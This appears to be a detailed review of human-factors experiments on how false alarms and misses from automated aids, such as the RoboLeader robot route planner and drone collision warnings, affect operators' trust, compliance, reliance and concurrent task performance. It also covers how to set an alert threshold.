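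With the unreliable aids, opinion was more evenly divided: 41% depended mainly on the belt and 36% on the diagram. Spatial ability correlated fairly strongly (.51) with a preference for the belt. Chen and Terrence suggest that people with high spatial ability can more easily translate a buzz on the body into a direction on the screen. They also think that preferring the diagram may itself have reduced performance, because students can't watch the scene while looking at the diagram.

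The students' preference may therefore be a poor guide to which cue works better for them. The belt leaves the eyes free, but that helps little if a person can't easily interpret it. Chen and Terrence propose drawing the cue directly on the view of the scene so that people who prefer a visual cue don't have to look away, but they did not test this.

### Later versions and a better test

The researchers reported the interaction in several publications, but these describe the same gunner experiments and so add no new evidence for it. Chen and Terrence (2009), in *Effects of imperfect automation and individual differences on concurrent performance*, repeat the conclusion that false alarms do more harm to people with high attentional control scores and misses to people with low scores. They suggest selecting robot operators as a possible application. Chen's book chapter covers both the perfect-cueing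 and unreliable-aid experiments. In its introduction, Chen suggests that people with poor attentional control may be more prone to complacency, which is more specific than the expectation in the 2008 report. Chen's 2011 paper states that attentional control significantly affected how people dealt with unreliable aids. Chen and other Army researchers examined attentional control again in experiments with four robots.

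Choosing operators by questionnaire would require much stronger evidence than a study of 24 students. If false alarms lower high scorers' performance by 17 percentage points, as in the adjusted averages, an experiment would need about 20 high scorers with each aid to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This experiment had seven with one aid and five with the other. It would also help to score people before assigning them to aids, so that attentional control and spatial ability are balanced between the groups, and to include a scenario with no aid.

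Chen and Terrence recommend adding a test of how well people actually switch between tasks, and name SYNWORK, a computerised test in which people do several tasks at once. This could also help to decide between the explanations. If misses are harmful because people are poor at multitasking, the test should be better than the questionnaire at predicting who suffers from them. If people ignore alerts because they are confident in their own abilities, the questionnaire should better predict who leaves true alerts unanswered, even among people who do equally well on the test.

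## Supervising four robots through an error-prone software agent

In later experiments, the Army researchers Chen and Barnes gave operators an aid that proposed actions, whereas the gunner's aid had pointed at targets. The new aid, a software agent called RoboLeader, replanned the routes of a team of ground robots when battlefield conditions changed. The operator supervised the robots and searched their video for armed insurgents. RoboLeader didn't look for targets, so target search was now the concurrent task.

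*RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) describes the agent and why it was built. It cites a review by Wang and colleagues, who concluded that adding robots stops helping a single operator somewhere between four and nine or more. They also argued that for large teams, automating navigation matters more than improving target cueing.

### How RoboLeader changes a route

When a hostile area appears on the map, RoboLeader checks whether any robot's planned route crosses it. If so, it picks a point on each side of the area and calculates a path tightly around it, using a version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. It then inserts this detour into the old route, so that the robot still covers most of its assigned ground. If a high-priority area appears instead, RoboLeader chooses a robot to divert and plans one path to the area and another from there to the robot's original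 destination. The operator sees the proposed route on the map and either accepts it with a click or changes it by dragging its waypoints.

The first experiment used a RoboLeader that made no errors. Thirty people supervised four robots in one scenario and eight in another, half of them with the agent and half without. With four robots, people found 77% of targets with RoboLeader and 75% without it. With eight, they found 63% and 61%. The agent thus gave no detectable help with the search, much as a perfect fault alert had not helped drone pilots find bunkers. But people with RoboLeader finished their missions in 20.7 minutes, against 23.8 for those without it, not counting time spent on replanning. This suggests that its routes were more efficient than the ones people planned themselves.

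### False alarms and misses in a recommendation

An aid like this gives a false alarm when it proposes a route change although nothing has happened that calls for one. It misses when an event does call for a route change and it doesn't propose one.

False alarms and misses leave the operator with different amounts of work. An operator who rejects a needless proposal loses only the time spent checking it, while one who accepts it sends a robot on a pointless detour. After a miss, the robot keeps following its old plan, perhaps into a hostile area, until the operator notices the event and plans a new route by hand. A missed target, by contrast, requires little work beyond noticing it.

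The agent can also be right that a route needs changing but propose a bad new route, an error that a simple alert can't make. The experiment on errors varied only whether RoboLeader made a proposal.

Operators could easily check a proposal against the map. Every real event put a coloured square there, red for a hostile area and blue for a high-priority one, so a proposal without a square was a false alarm. Misses were just as easy to see, because a new square appeared with no proposal, but only if the operator happened to look at the map.

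### Forty operators and four versions of the agent

Chen, Barnes and Kenny first reported the experiment in a 2011 conference paper, *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*. Their Army report, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, has the same design and main findings. In 2012, Chen and Barnes published the fullest account, which the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013) reprints. The three accounts count as one experiment.

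Forty people from the Orlando area, 23 of them men, took part. Ten used each version of RoboLeader, and all supervised four robots in two scenarios of about 30 minutes. The researchers told participants whether their version was prone to false alarms or misses, and whether it was "fairly but not always reliable" or "not always reliable". The table shows what happened in each scenario.

| Version | Events needing a new route | True proposals | False proposals | Misses |
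|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone, 60% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| False-alarm-prone, 90% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Miss-prone, 60% | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Miss-prone, 90% | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The reliability percentages include occasions when RoboLeader correctly made no proposal. The 60%-reliable false-alarm-prone version, for example, was right on five events and correctly made no proposal once, out of ten occasions. The number of such occasions is arbitrary, because a planner that runs continuously for half an hour is correct to propose nothing nearly all the time. Of the proposals operators received, 56% were true with this version, 83% with the 90%-reliable false-alarm-prone version, and all with the miss-prone versions.

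The miss-prone scenarios also had twice as many real events as the false-alarm-prone ones, so people with a miss-prone agent had twice as many necessary route changes to deal with, whether or not RoboLeader proposed them. This complicates every comparison between the two types of error.

Besides supervising the routes, participants had to find ten insurgents per scenario. The four video feeds appeared as thumbnails too small to identify anyone, so participants had to enlarge them one at a time. They also reset gauges that drifted out of range and typed an answer to a recorded question every 30 seconds. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank and they answered a question that tested their situation awareness (their knowledge of what was happening in the mission), such as which robot was closest to a given area.

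### Results for each task

The table averages the published results over both reliability levels and both scenarios. Workload is a rating out of 100.

| | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Route changes (automated task) | 97% | 71% |
| Insurgents found | 84% | 59% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 20% | 35% |
| Time to reset a gauge | 4.2 s | 3.6 s |
| Recorded questions answered correctly | 84% | 85% |
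| Workload | 69 | 76 |

Misses were associated with worse performance than false alarms on both the automated task of changing routes ($F(1, 35) = 161.7$) and the search for insurgents ($F(1, 35) = 45.7$). Values above about 4.1 are significant, so the statistical evidence is much stronger here than in the drone and gunner experiments. Situation awareness, however, was better with misses ($F(1, 35) = 8.5$). The type of error made no significant difference to the gauges, the recorded questions or the workload ratings.

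Chen and Barnes attribute the pattern to where operators looked. An operator who expects misses has to keep scanning the map for new squares, and so learns more about where the robots are but sees less of the video. Meyer's theory predicts this loss of reliance and the resulting harm to a concurrent task. Chen and Barnes had no eye tracker, so their main evidence for this explanation is the situation awareness scores. Those scores were low in both groups, at about one correct answer in five with false alarms and fewer than two in five with misses.

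Another possible explanation is the difference in the number of events. Ten events take more time than five, and someone who has replanned several routes by hand has studied the map closely. Chen and Barnes argue that the number of manual changes was not the crucial factor. Operators had to make eight changes themselves with the 60% miss-prone version and two with the 90% version, but the number of insurgents they found did not differ significantly. In the first experiment, people who replanned six routes by hand also found about as many targets as those with a perfect RoboLeader.

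This is a reasonable argument about manual work, but both comparisons hold the total number of events constant. Neither shows the effect of doubling that total, as happened between the false-alarm-prone and miss-prone groups.

### The effect of higher reliability

Raising the agent's reliability to 90% did not remove the difference between the miss-prone and false-alarm-prone versions. People using the more reliable miss-prone version found 63% of the insurgents, compared with 55% for the less reliable one. People using the false-alarm-prone versions found an average of 84%, and their situation awareness was also higher, at 33% against 20%. Higher reliability lowered rated workload by roughly nine points.

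Surprisingly, much of the gap remained when the agent missed only two events in half an hour. One possible reason is that operators who know RoboLeader may miss an event, but not when, have to keep watching the map whether there will be two misses or eight. The other is that part of the gap came from the five extra events, which were present at both levels of reliability. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it could have if every group had faced the same number of real events.

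Reliability affected the route changes only with the miss-prone agent, where the score rose from 66% to 76%. With the false-alarm-prone agent, the score was 97% at both reliability levels.

The rise is small given how many more changes the 90% version proposed. The 60% version proposed two of the ten changes, so its users must have made at least 4.6 of the other eight by themselves, on average. The 90% version proposed eight. Anyone who accepted every proposal and never looked for a missed event should have scored 80%, but the average was 76%. Some true proposals must have gone unanswered or led to an unacceptable route, even though this version never gave a false alarm. Separate scores for proposed and missed events would have shown how many.

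### What the route-changing score counts

The published averages suggest that the two kinds of agent had different scoring rules, so the 97% for the false-alarm-prone agent may be weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than it looks.

If the score covered only the five real events each person faced, the average for a group of ten would have to be a multiple of 2 percentage points. The four averages for the false-alarm-prone groups were 97.8%, 95.6%, 95.0% and 98.3%. These averages and the published standard deviations fit scores out of nine and out of six, the total numbers of true and false proposals that the two versions of the agent made. The score therefore seems to include how people responded to the false proposals.

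Chen and Barnes label the measure "% correct" in their table, but their text describes it as the percentage of routes that participants edited. If it counts correct decisions, participants accepted nearly all the true proposals and rejected nearly all the false ones. If it counts edits, they accepted nearly all the false ones too, and sent robots on many needless detours. The first reading is more likely, given the label and how easily participants could check the map for a square. It would also fit the finding by Manzey and colleagues that the cry-wolf effect is much smaller when people can check an alarm.

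On either reading, people rarely ignored a true proposal, even when only five in nine were true. They may still have hesitated, as drone pilots did in the eye-tracking experiment, but the RoboLeader results don't include response times for proposals.

### A crowded scene

The researchers also varied visual density (how cluttered the scene was). One scenario had about 600 civilians, and the other added about 600 friendly soldiers. Participants found roughly 64% of insurgents in the more crowded scenario and 78% in the other ($F(1, 35) = 12.2$), and they rated workload about five points higher in the crowded one.

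Insurgents dressed like the civilians but carried weapons, so when no soldiers were present, any armed person was a target. The soldiers were also armed, so when they were present, operators had to check clothing as well as weapons. The drop in performance could come from having more people to look through, from the harder judgement about each of them, or from both.

Chen and Barnes report no interaction between density and error type, though in theory misses should do more harm when the search is harder, because time spent on the map then hurts performance more. People switched between the video feeds less often in the crowded scenario, presumably because each view took longer to search.

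### Attentional control, spatial ability and gaming

The RoboLeader experiment did not reproduce the crossover from the gunner study, in which people with low attentional control scores did better with false alarms and those with high scores did better with misses. Low scorers again did worse than high scorers when the agent was miss-prone, but the two groups did about equally well when it was false-alarm-prone. The results gave no sign that false alarms particularly harmed high scorers, an effect that had also been the weaker half of the crossover in the gunner study.

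The half of the pattern that reappeared is clearest in the route changes. With the 60% miss-prone agent, high scorers made 73% of the changes and low scorers made 60%, while with the 90% version both groups made 76%. Across all five tasks combined, high scorers did better than low scorers with the miss-prone agents ($p$ = .012), but the two groups did not differ significantly with the false-alarm-prone agents.

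Showing that error type changes the effect of attentional control takes a direct test of the interaction, which Chen and Barnes don't report for these measures. A significant difference with one agent and a non-significant one with the other is not enough. On the route changes, nearly everyone scored close to 100% with false alarms, which also left hardly any room for a difference.

Chen and Barnes attribute the difference between the two experiments to how easily operators could check the automation. The gunners had their two jobs on separate monitors, so they had to turn away from the robot to check a cue. RoboLeader's operators had everything on one screen and could check a proposal by glancing at the map, so high scorers had little reason to ignore it.

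Chen and Barnes consider two explanations for the low scorers' trouble with misses. Low scorers may save effort by leaving the routes to the agent, or they may be worse at noticing a new square while doing several other jobs. People who deliberately neglected the map should have had more attention for the video and the gauges, but low scorers did worse across all the tasks. Chen and Barnes therefore lean towards a difference in ability. The trust questionnaire fits that explanation, because low and high scorers gave RoboLeader similar ratings, as they had with the gunner's aid. Ratings were also similar between people with the false-alarm-prone agent and people with the miss-prone one.

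Attentional control also predicted how fast people reset the gauges. The published $F$ of 84.7 doesn't match the published effect size, which implies an $F$ of about 16, but either value would be highly significant. According to Chen and colleagues, attentional control affected performance on the secondary tasks (the gauges and recorded questions) more than on the primary ones.

Spatial ability predicted performance on the two tasks that needed the most visual scanning. People with high spatial ability made more route changes, with the largest gap in the 60% miss-prone group (74% against 56%), though that gap comes from only ten people. They also found more insurgents, especially in the crowded scenario. The overall difference in insurgents found is borderline. The reported $p$ is .045, but the published $F$ of 4.1 gives a $p$ of almost exactly .05.

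Frequent video game players reset the gauges faster than infequent players. Their advantage in situation awareness was not significant ($p$ = .076), although Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2011) found a significant one in another RoboLeader experiment. Chen and Barnes also report that gaming experience improved multitasking overall, with $p$ = .04, but their $F(5, 34)$ of 2.42 gives a value slightly above .05. The experiment did not assign people to play games, so people who already had quick eyes and good memories may have been more likely to take up gaming.

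### Why a route planner need not behave like a target cue

The gunner's aid automated target detection, so its misses could directly reduce the number of targets found. RoboLeader's misses could do so only by drawing attention to the map. Two experiments that both find that misses reduce target detection may therefore have found quite different effects.

RoboLeader's false alarms were also easy to reject, because one look at the map was enough. If checking a proposal had meant enlarging a video feed and searching it for an obstacle, four false alarms could have taken much more time from the search for insurgents.

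Operators may seldom be able to check a real route planner against the map so easily. The planning software that Chen and colleagues describe needs complete information about the events it responds to. In the experiment, the map showed every event correctly, while RoboLeader missed some and falsely detected others. In the field, the map and the planner would probably draw on the same reports. A mistaken report of a hostile area would then cause a needless detour and also put a red square on the map that seemed to justify it. If a hostile area went unreported, the planner would not suggest a detour, and the map would have no red square to reveal the omission.

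## Distrust or noticeability: explanations and a 2026 drone experiment

In the laboratory tracking experiment, people whose aid never missed a failure still tracked badly while it was silent. Silence always meant that nothing had failed, so something other than misses must have drawn their attention away from tracking. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the alerts may interrupt people, that false alarms may be so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole aid, or that people may study the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert. These causes could also work together. A simpler possibility is that people have one general level of trust in an aid, which any kind of error lowers.

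### What each explanation predicts

A sudden sound can involuntarily pull a listener's attention away from a visual task, an effect called auditory preemption. Wickens and Colcombe found some evidence of it in their cockpit experiments. If interruptions are the cause, the harm should depend on the total number of alerts, true and false. Dixon and colleagues therefore suggest giving every group the same number of attention-grabbing events, which should remove the effect.

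Their own results count against the simplest version of this explanation. Participants heard 8 alerts with the miss-prone aid, 40 with the perfect aid and 72 with the false-alarm-prone aid, yet they tracked better with the perfect aid than with the miss-prone one. The timing of the alerts is also a problem. Alerts came no later than 12 seconds into a 30-second trial, so at least 18 seconds passed before the researchers began scoring the next trial. Participants usually responded within about two seconds, so an alert would have had to disturb their tracking long after they had responded to it.

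The noticeability explanation rests on the fact that people can lose trust only over errors they know about. Aids A and B from the earlier example each make eight errors in 20 events, so both are right 60% of the time. If an operator notices seven of aid A's eight false alarms but only two of aid B's eight misses, aid A will seem right 65% of the time and aid B 90%. Dixon and colleagues suggest that operators then don't distinguish false alarms from misses, and come to see the false-alarm-prone aid as error-prone in general. They also point out that false alarms are often annoying, which could make each one reduce trust more. If this explanation is right, equally noticeable misses should lower trust just as much, and should also make people slower to act on alerts.

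This account fits the tracking experiment poorly, though it is plausible for many real alarms. Dixon and colleagues say that an operator can detect a false alarm immediately, while a miss might go unnoticed until the end of the trial. But their participants accepted a far larger share of the false alarms than of the misses, so false alarms seem to have been harder to recognise with such a difficult gauge. The green or red flash at the end of each trial also let people work out whether the aid had been right. They therefore had good information about both kinds of error, so if false alarms damaged general trust more in this experiment, it was probably because they were annoying or frequently demanded a decision.

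Preparation is a better explanation, because reading each trial's new safe range early could save time once an alert came. Dixon and colleagues doubt it because people with the false-alarm-prone aid took longer to decide than the other groups. That objection isn't very strong, because people with a perfect or miss-prone aid could press the key as soon as they heard an alert, whereas those with the false-alarm-prone aid had to check the gauge first. They might have taken even longer without preparing. A better test would compare people who can look in advance with people who can't, all using the same aid. If preparation is the cause, hiding the range until the alert sounds should bring tracking back to normal.

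Preparation explains less in the drone simulator. Wickens and colleagues found that pilots looked at the gauges more with the false-alarm-prone aid, but these extra looks would have saved them very little time, because a coloured bar is quick to read.

If people have a single level of trust in an aid, any error should make them both comply less and rely less, and two aids they trust equally should get the same compliance and the same reliance. The noticeability account can also be true, and it adds only a reason why false alarms might lower general trust more than misses do.

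In the blurred-digit experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, every aided trial began with a red or green cue, so making the red cue less accurate didn't add interruptions. The digits appeared only after the cue, so nobody could look at them in advance. Reliance on the green cues still disappeared when the red ones became less accurate, so interruption and preparation can't be the only reasons why false alarms affect reliance. They could still account for much of the poor tracking in the laboratory experiment. The digit experiment didn't test that, because its students had no concurrent task to neglect.

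### One kind of trust or several

In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, the study in which people searched aerial photographs for weapons, Rice (2009) used state-trace analysis to test whether compliance and reliance both depend on a single level of trust. Each version of the aid gives one point on a graph, with compliance on one axis and reliance on the other. If both behaviours depend on one level of trust and neither falls when trust rises, moving from a less trusted aid to a more trusted one can never raise one behaviour while lowering the other. All the points must then lie on a single curve that never slopes downward.

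The curve may be steep in one place and flat in another, so the test doesn't assume that trust affects the two behaviours equally. The main results of the tracking experiment would therefore pass, because their three points fit a curve with a flat stretch. Researchers need more points to see whether a single curve holds, and they can get them by varying the aid's reliability as well as the type of error.

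Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, did this with a similar task. Participants decided whether each image in a series contained an enemy target, and the aid gave its recommendation before they saw the image. Rice and Hunt compared four models and concluded that only a model with several processes could explain how people behaved, and they call the evidence conclusive. The two 2009 publications are so similar in method and subject that it is safer to treat them as one line of evidence than as two independent confirmations.

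"Conclusive" is also too strong if the several processes are supposed to be several kinds of trust. Points that don't fit a single curve show that at least two things influence behaviour, but the second may not be a feeling of trust. Someone could trust a false-alarm-prone aid and a miss-prone one equally overall, yet comply less with the first because they know its alerts need double-checking.

State-trace analysis also can't remove the problem with raw agreement scores, which can show a crossover even among people who ignore the aid.

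### Errors that spread from one aid to another

Operators often have several aids at once, so researchers can test whether distrust spreads to an aid that has made no errors. According to system-wide trust theory, people treat multiple aids as one entity, so an unreliable aid lowers trust in the others. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) combined this theory with the concepts of compliance and reliance to find out whether the effects of false alarms spread differently from those of misses.

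Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, describe a closely related experiment. Participants monitored eight gauges for failures, each with its own aid. One aid was right 70% of the time and made either false alarms or misses. The other seven were always right. A participant who judged each aid by its own record would have fully trusted those seven, whereas one who judged all eight together would have expected them to be right about 96% of the time, the average if every aid gives equally many judgements.

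Both false alarms and misses from the one bad aid changed how people used the seven perfect ones. False alarms had the larger effect on both compliance and reliance. This is close to what the noticeability account predicts, which is that both kinds of error lower general trust and false alarms lower it more. The effect is also hard to attribute to preparation, because the perfect aids never gave a false alarm that people needed to prepare for.

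Distrust is only one possible cause. A participant who keeps checking the bad aid's gauge has less time for the other aids, and could neglect their alerts without doubting them. Generalising may also have been sensible. If one of a set of eight identical-looking aids turns out to be faulty, it is reasonable to question the others' reliability, at least until they have their own track record.

Jackson (2026) found the same kind of spread with drones in a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*. Participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The experiment compared 60% with 90% reliability, and false alarms with misses. A drone with low reliability reduced participants' trust in a perfectly reliable drone and their use of it. Jackson attributes this to low reliability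 and reports no difference between false alarms and misses in how far their effects spread.

Experience may limit how far distrust spreads from one aid to another. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports on research by the US Air Force and two contractors into whether one unreliable drone lowers trust in the rest of its group. Experienced pilots could tell the unreliable drone from the others. Most of the experiments on false alarms and misses used students, who had only an hour or two to learn how their aid behaved, so the results may exaggerate how readily a trained operator blames one aid for another's errors.

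### Trust as the link between errors and behaviour

The experiments so far infer trust from what people do. A mediation analysis instead measures trust separately and asks whether it carries the effect of the errors. The researcher estimates how much the errors lower trust, $a$, and then how much behaviour changes with trust among people whose aids made the same errors, $b$. The part of the effect that passes through trust is

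$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

If errors don't change trust, or trust doesn't affect behaviour, the product is zero and the errors must act on behaviour in some other way.

Chancey and Handley, with James Bliss and Yusuke Yamani, propose that trust can play this role only when the operator faces a salient choice and depending on the aid carries some risk. An operator who has no alternative to the aid will use it regardless of trust, and one with nothing at stake has little reason to care whether it is right.

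The first condition suggests a difference between alerts and silence. An alert makes the operator decide whether to act, check or carry on, while silence doesn't prompt any decision. During silence, an operator may look at the gauges out of habit, or stop looking because the camera view is interesting. Trust should then predict compliance better than it predicts reliance. If so, researchers could use a trust questionnaire to predict fairly well who will ignore alerts, but it would be little help in predicting who will stop checking during silence.

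A later experiment on drone collision avoidance found this pattern. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) reports early results in which trust mediated the effect of an aid's errors on compliance but not on reliance. The study appeared in *Human Factors* in February 2026.

### Equally noticeable errors in a collision-avoidance task

Earlier experiments had found that false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance differently, but the false alarms had usually been easier to notice. The difference might therefore have come from noticeability rather than trust in the aid. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* by making both kinds of error equally noticeable and testing whether the difference remained.

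Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones using an aid that warned of possible collisions. The setting was civil, as NASA's Langley Research Center supported the work as part of its research on moving passengers and goods by air within and between cities and rural areas. According to Yamani, one of the aid's four versions was always right and the other three were right 70% of the time. The errors of those three leaned towards false alarms, towards misses or towards neither.

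The researchers measured trust with two questionnaires. Jian and colleagues' 2000 questionnaire measures trust in an automated system in general. The other, from Chancey's earlier work, measures three kinds of trust, based on how well an aid performs, how it works and what its designers meant it to do. On both questionnaires, people trusted a perfect aid more than one that made false alarms or misses. The two types of error lowered all three kinds of trust by similar amounts. Trust grew during the experiment only with the perfect aid.

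People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's distinction predicts. They trusted both about equally, so a single level of trust can't easily explain the difference. Unequal noticeability can't explain it either, provided the matching worked.

If false alarms and misses lower trust equally, then in the mediation analysis $a$ is close to zero when comparing the two aids, and so is the indirect effect. Trust therefore can't explain why people complied less with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one. It may explain why they complied less with error-prone aids in general than with a perfect aid, but even that is uncertain because researchers can't randomly assign people a level of trust. People who happened to follow the alerts may have come to trust the aid as a result.

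#### Did equal noticeability make trust equal?

The trust results are what the noticeability account predicts. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on automated decision aids, found that false alarms reduced trust significantly more than misses did. If that happened because people noticed more of the false alarms, making both errors equally noticeable should close the gap. The 2026 experiment found no clear gap. The operators supervising robots through RoboLeader, who could see either kind of error on their map, also gave similar trust ratings to its two versions.

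But Jackson and colleagues kept noticeability equal throughout, so their experiment can't show its effect. Trust might have fallen equally in their task even if false alarms had been easier to notice. The 2004 thesis used a different task, so comparing the two studies is only suggestive. The thesis also found that people often underestimated an aid's reliability. Overlooking errors should make an aid seem more reliable, so people must also have given too much weight to the errors they noticed.

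Two equally noticeable errors can differ in how serious they seem. A false collision warning might cause a short detour, while a miss might destroy a drone. If people noticed both but minded the misses more, that could have offset some of their annoyance at the false alarms.

The finding that trust was "similar" is also fairly imprecise, because the experiment was small. If the researchers divided the 68 participants equally among the four versions, each group had 17 people. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is large. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust between the false-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids.

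*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) comes closer to the missing manipulation by varying how noticeable an aid's errors were. It also varied how much experience people had with the aid, and measured how well they estimated its reliability. A similar study that also measured compliance and reliance would show whether noticeability affects what people do as well as what they believe.

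#### Agreement with the aid and attention during silence

We learn less from the experiment about the original puzzle of why operators would rely less on an aid that never misses. Yamani defines compliance as agreement with the aid when it signals, and reliance as agreement when it doesn't. Dixon and colleagues found the same crossover in agreement, but the harm false alarms did to reliance appeared only in their participants' tracking.

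In the collision task, too, false alarms may have drawn some attention away from other work, even though participants relied more on the false-alarm-prone aid. To test this, researchers would need to compare performance on a concurrent task between the false-alarm-prone aid and the perfect one while the aids are silent.

Part of the crossover could also come from people judging conflicts by eye and ignoring the aid, unless the researchers scored the aid's right and wrong answers separately.

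#### From collision warnings to target search

Yamani calls error rates of about 30%, like those in this experiment, unrealistically high, and describes a next study with a much more reliable aid. The results could change, because participants who see many errors soon learn whether the aid tends to give false alarms or miss targets, and can adjust how they respond when it alerts and when it doesn't. An operator who sees one error a week has little to learn from, and may remember only that the aid was wrong.

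Jackson and colleagues controlled how noticeable the aid's errors were, and this differs between collision avoidance and target search. Operators can tell that the aid missed a collision course when two drones collide or nearly do so, but they see no such sign when both they and the aid overlook a camouflaged vehicle. Misses and false alarms are therefore rarely equally noticeable in the work that the Army's cueing aids are meant for, and surveillance operators may keep trusting a miss-prone aid that they would distrust if they knew how much it had missed.

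## Where to set the alert threshold

Signal detection theory has a standard formula for the best alert threshold, based on how often targets occur and how good or bad each outcome is (hit, miss, false alarm or correct rejection). The formula suits a machine that acts on its own signals, such as a smoke detector that turns on a sprinkler. A cueing aid helps only if an operator responds to it, and operators respond differently when the threshold changes. The formula can therefore give a threshold at which operators find fewer targets than they would at another.

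### The formula for an aid working alone

Let $p$ be the share of scenes that contain a target, $V_H$ and $V_{CR}$ the values of a hit and a correct rejection, and $C_M$ and $C_{FA}$ the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The aid should signal when its evidence is more than $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a scene with a target as from an empty one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_H + C_M}$$

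Alerting when a target is present gains the value of a hit and avoids the harm of a miss, while alerting when no target is present gives up the value of a correct rejection and incurs the harm of a false alarm. An alert is worthwhile when the gain, weighted by the chance of a target, exceeds the loss, weighted by the chance of an empty scene. On the evidence scale with two bell curves, this puts the threshold $\ln(\beta^*)/d'$ standard deviations above the midpoint between their peaks.

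For example, suppose an aid has a $d'$ of 2.9 and 1% of scenes contain a target. If $V_H + C_M$ equals $V_{CR} + C_{FA}$, then $\beta^*$ is 99 and the threshold is 1.6 standard deviations above the midpoint. The aid then catches 45% of targets and gives about one false alarm per 1,000 scenes. If $V_H + C_M$ is 99 times $V_{CR} + C_{FA}$, then $\beta^*$ is 1 and the threshold is at the midpoint. The aid then catches 93% of targets and gives about 73 false alarms per 1,000 scenes.

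The threshold should be higher when targets are rare and lower when misses have serious consequences. These requirements conflict when a target is both rare and dangerous to miss. Colcombe describes this conflict in aviation, where another aircraft seldom enters a pilot's protected airspace but may cause a collision when it does.

### Adding the operator: an invented example

The formula gives every hit the same value, but a hit is worth less if false alarms have made operators less likely to respond to alerts. The value of a hit therefore depends on the threshold that the formula is used to set.

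In this invented example, an aid searches 1,000 video frames, 10 of which contain a target, and its engineers can choose between two thresholds. The thresholds give nearly the same $d'$ (2.93 and 2.85), so they could belong to the same detector.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| True cues | 9.5 | 7 |
| False cues | 99 | 9.9 |
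| Share of cues that are true | 9% | 41% |
| Share of true cues the operator acts on | 60% | 95% |
| Targets found through cues | 5.7 | 6.65 |
| Uncued targets found (30% of them) | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Total targets found | 5.85 | 7.55 |

The low threshold gives 2.5 more true cues and 89 more false ones, or about 36 false cues for each extra target. If we consider only the aid's output, the low threshold is better when missing a target is more than 36 times as bad as a false cue, and many commanders would probably say it is.

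Once the operator is included in the calculation, about 5.9 targets are found with the low threshold and about 7.6 with the high one. The low threshold also produces more false cues, so it is the worse choice no matter how much value is placed on finding a target.

Operators find more targets with the low threshold only if they act on more than about 78% of its true cues ($9.5 \times 0.78 + 0.15 \approx 7.55$). This break-even point falls to 70% if they find none of the uncued targets on their own, because they then never find the extra targets that the high threshold misses, and it rises to 86% if they find 60% of the uncued targets. The example also assumes that an operator who ignores a true cue never finds that target. If operators still find 30% of the targets whose cues they ignore, the break-even point is again about 70%.

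Checking cues also takes time. Operators can't tell true cues from false ones in advance, so suppose they respond to both at the same rate. They would then check about 65 cues with the low threshold and 16 with the high one. At ten seconds per check, this takes 11 minutes with the low threshold and less than three with the high one. If operators responded to 78% of the low threshold's cues, they would find as many targets as with the high threshold but spend 14 minutes on checks, leaving less time for any concurrent task.

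#### How far compliance might fall

Compliance could plausibly drop from 95% to 60%, but this is not certain. The gunners with a false-alarm-prone aid overlooked many of the targets it cued, even though more than half of its cues were true. At the high threshold, 41% of alerts are true, just above the 39% at which Getty and colleagues' participants still mostly responded quickly. At the low threshold, only 9% are true, far below the 25% at which they mostly responded slowly.

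Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier studies to estimate how closely behaviour follows an aid's accuracy. Blind compliance (acting on an alert without checking it) rose with the share of alerts that were true, with a slope of .74. Blind reliance (trusting the aid's silence without checking) rose with the share of silences that were correct, with a slope of .89. If the .74 slope applies to plain percentages and holds at such low values, a fall in the share of true alerts from 41% to 9% would lower blind compliance from 95% to about 71%, which is below the break-even point of 78%.

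But operators don't have to comply blindly for the low threshold to be better. Schuler also found that people checked more often when the aid was less accurate, and someone who checks a true cue may well find the target. If checking is easy, operators may act on many more than 71% of true cues, and the low threshold could be better. But they may skip checks that are hard, as in target search from a drone, or check and fail to recognise the target. A designer therefore has to measure how many true cues operators turn into found targets at each setting.

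### Evidence for a low threshold in the cockpit

Wickens and Colcombe favoured a low threshold. With the lower setting, which gave four false alarms for every miss, their pilots tracked slightly better and were far better at telling conflicts from harmless passes, with a $d'$ of 3.38 against 1.89. The aid's own $d'$ differed much less between the two settings (1.54 against 1.33). Lowering the threshold slowed responses by about a second when the tracking task was easy, but had no reliable effect overall.

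At the higher setting, the aid made as many misses as false alarms, although this setting is described as miss-prone. The experiments therefore show a benefit of moving from a balanced aid to a false-alarm-prone one. They didn't test an aid whose errors were mainly misses.

Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why detection improved so much. They suggest that pilots who responded later could judge better, because the aircraft had come closer and its path was clearer. But a delay of a second in some conditions seems too small to explain such a large difference. Chance differences between the two groups of 12 pilots could have contributed. However, in two further experiments by Colcombe, new groups with the lower threshold scored 2.6 and 3.7, also above 1.89. Those pilots had a different concurrent task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

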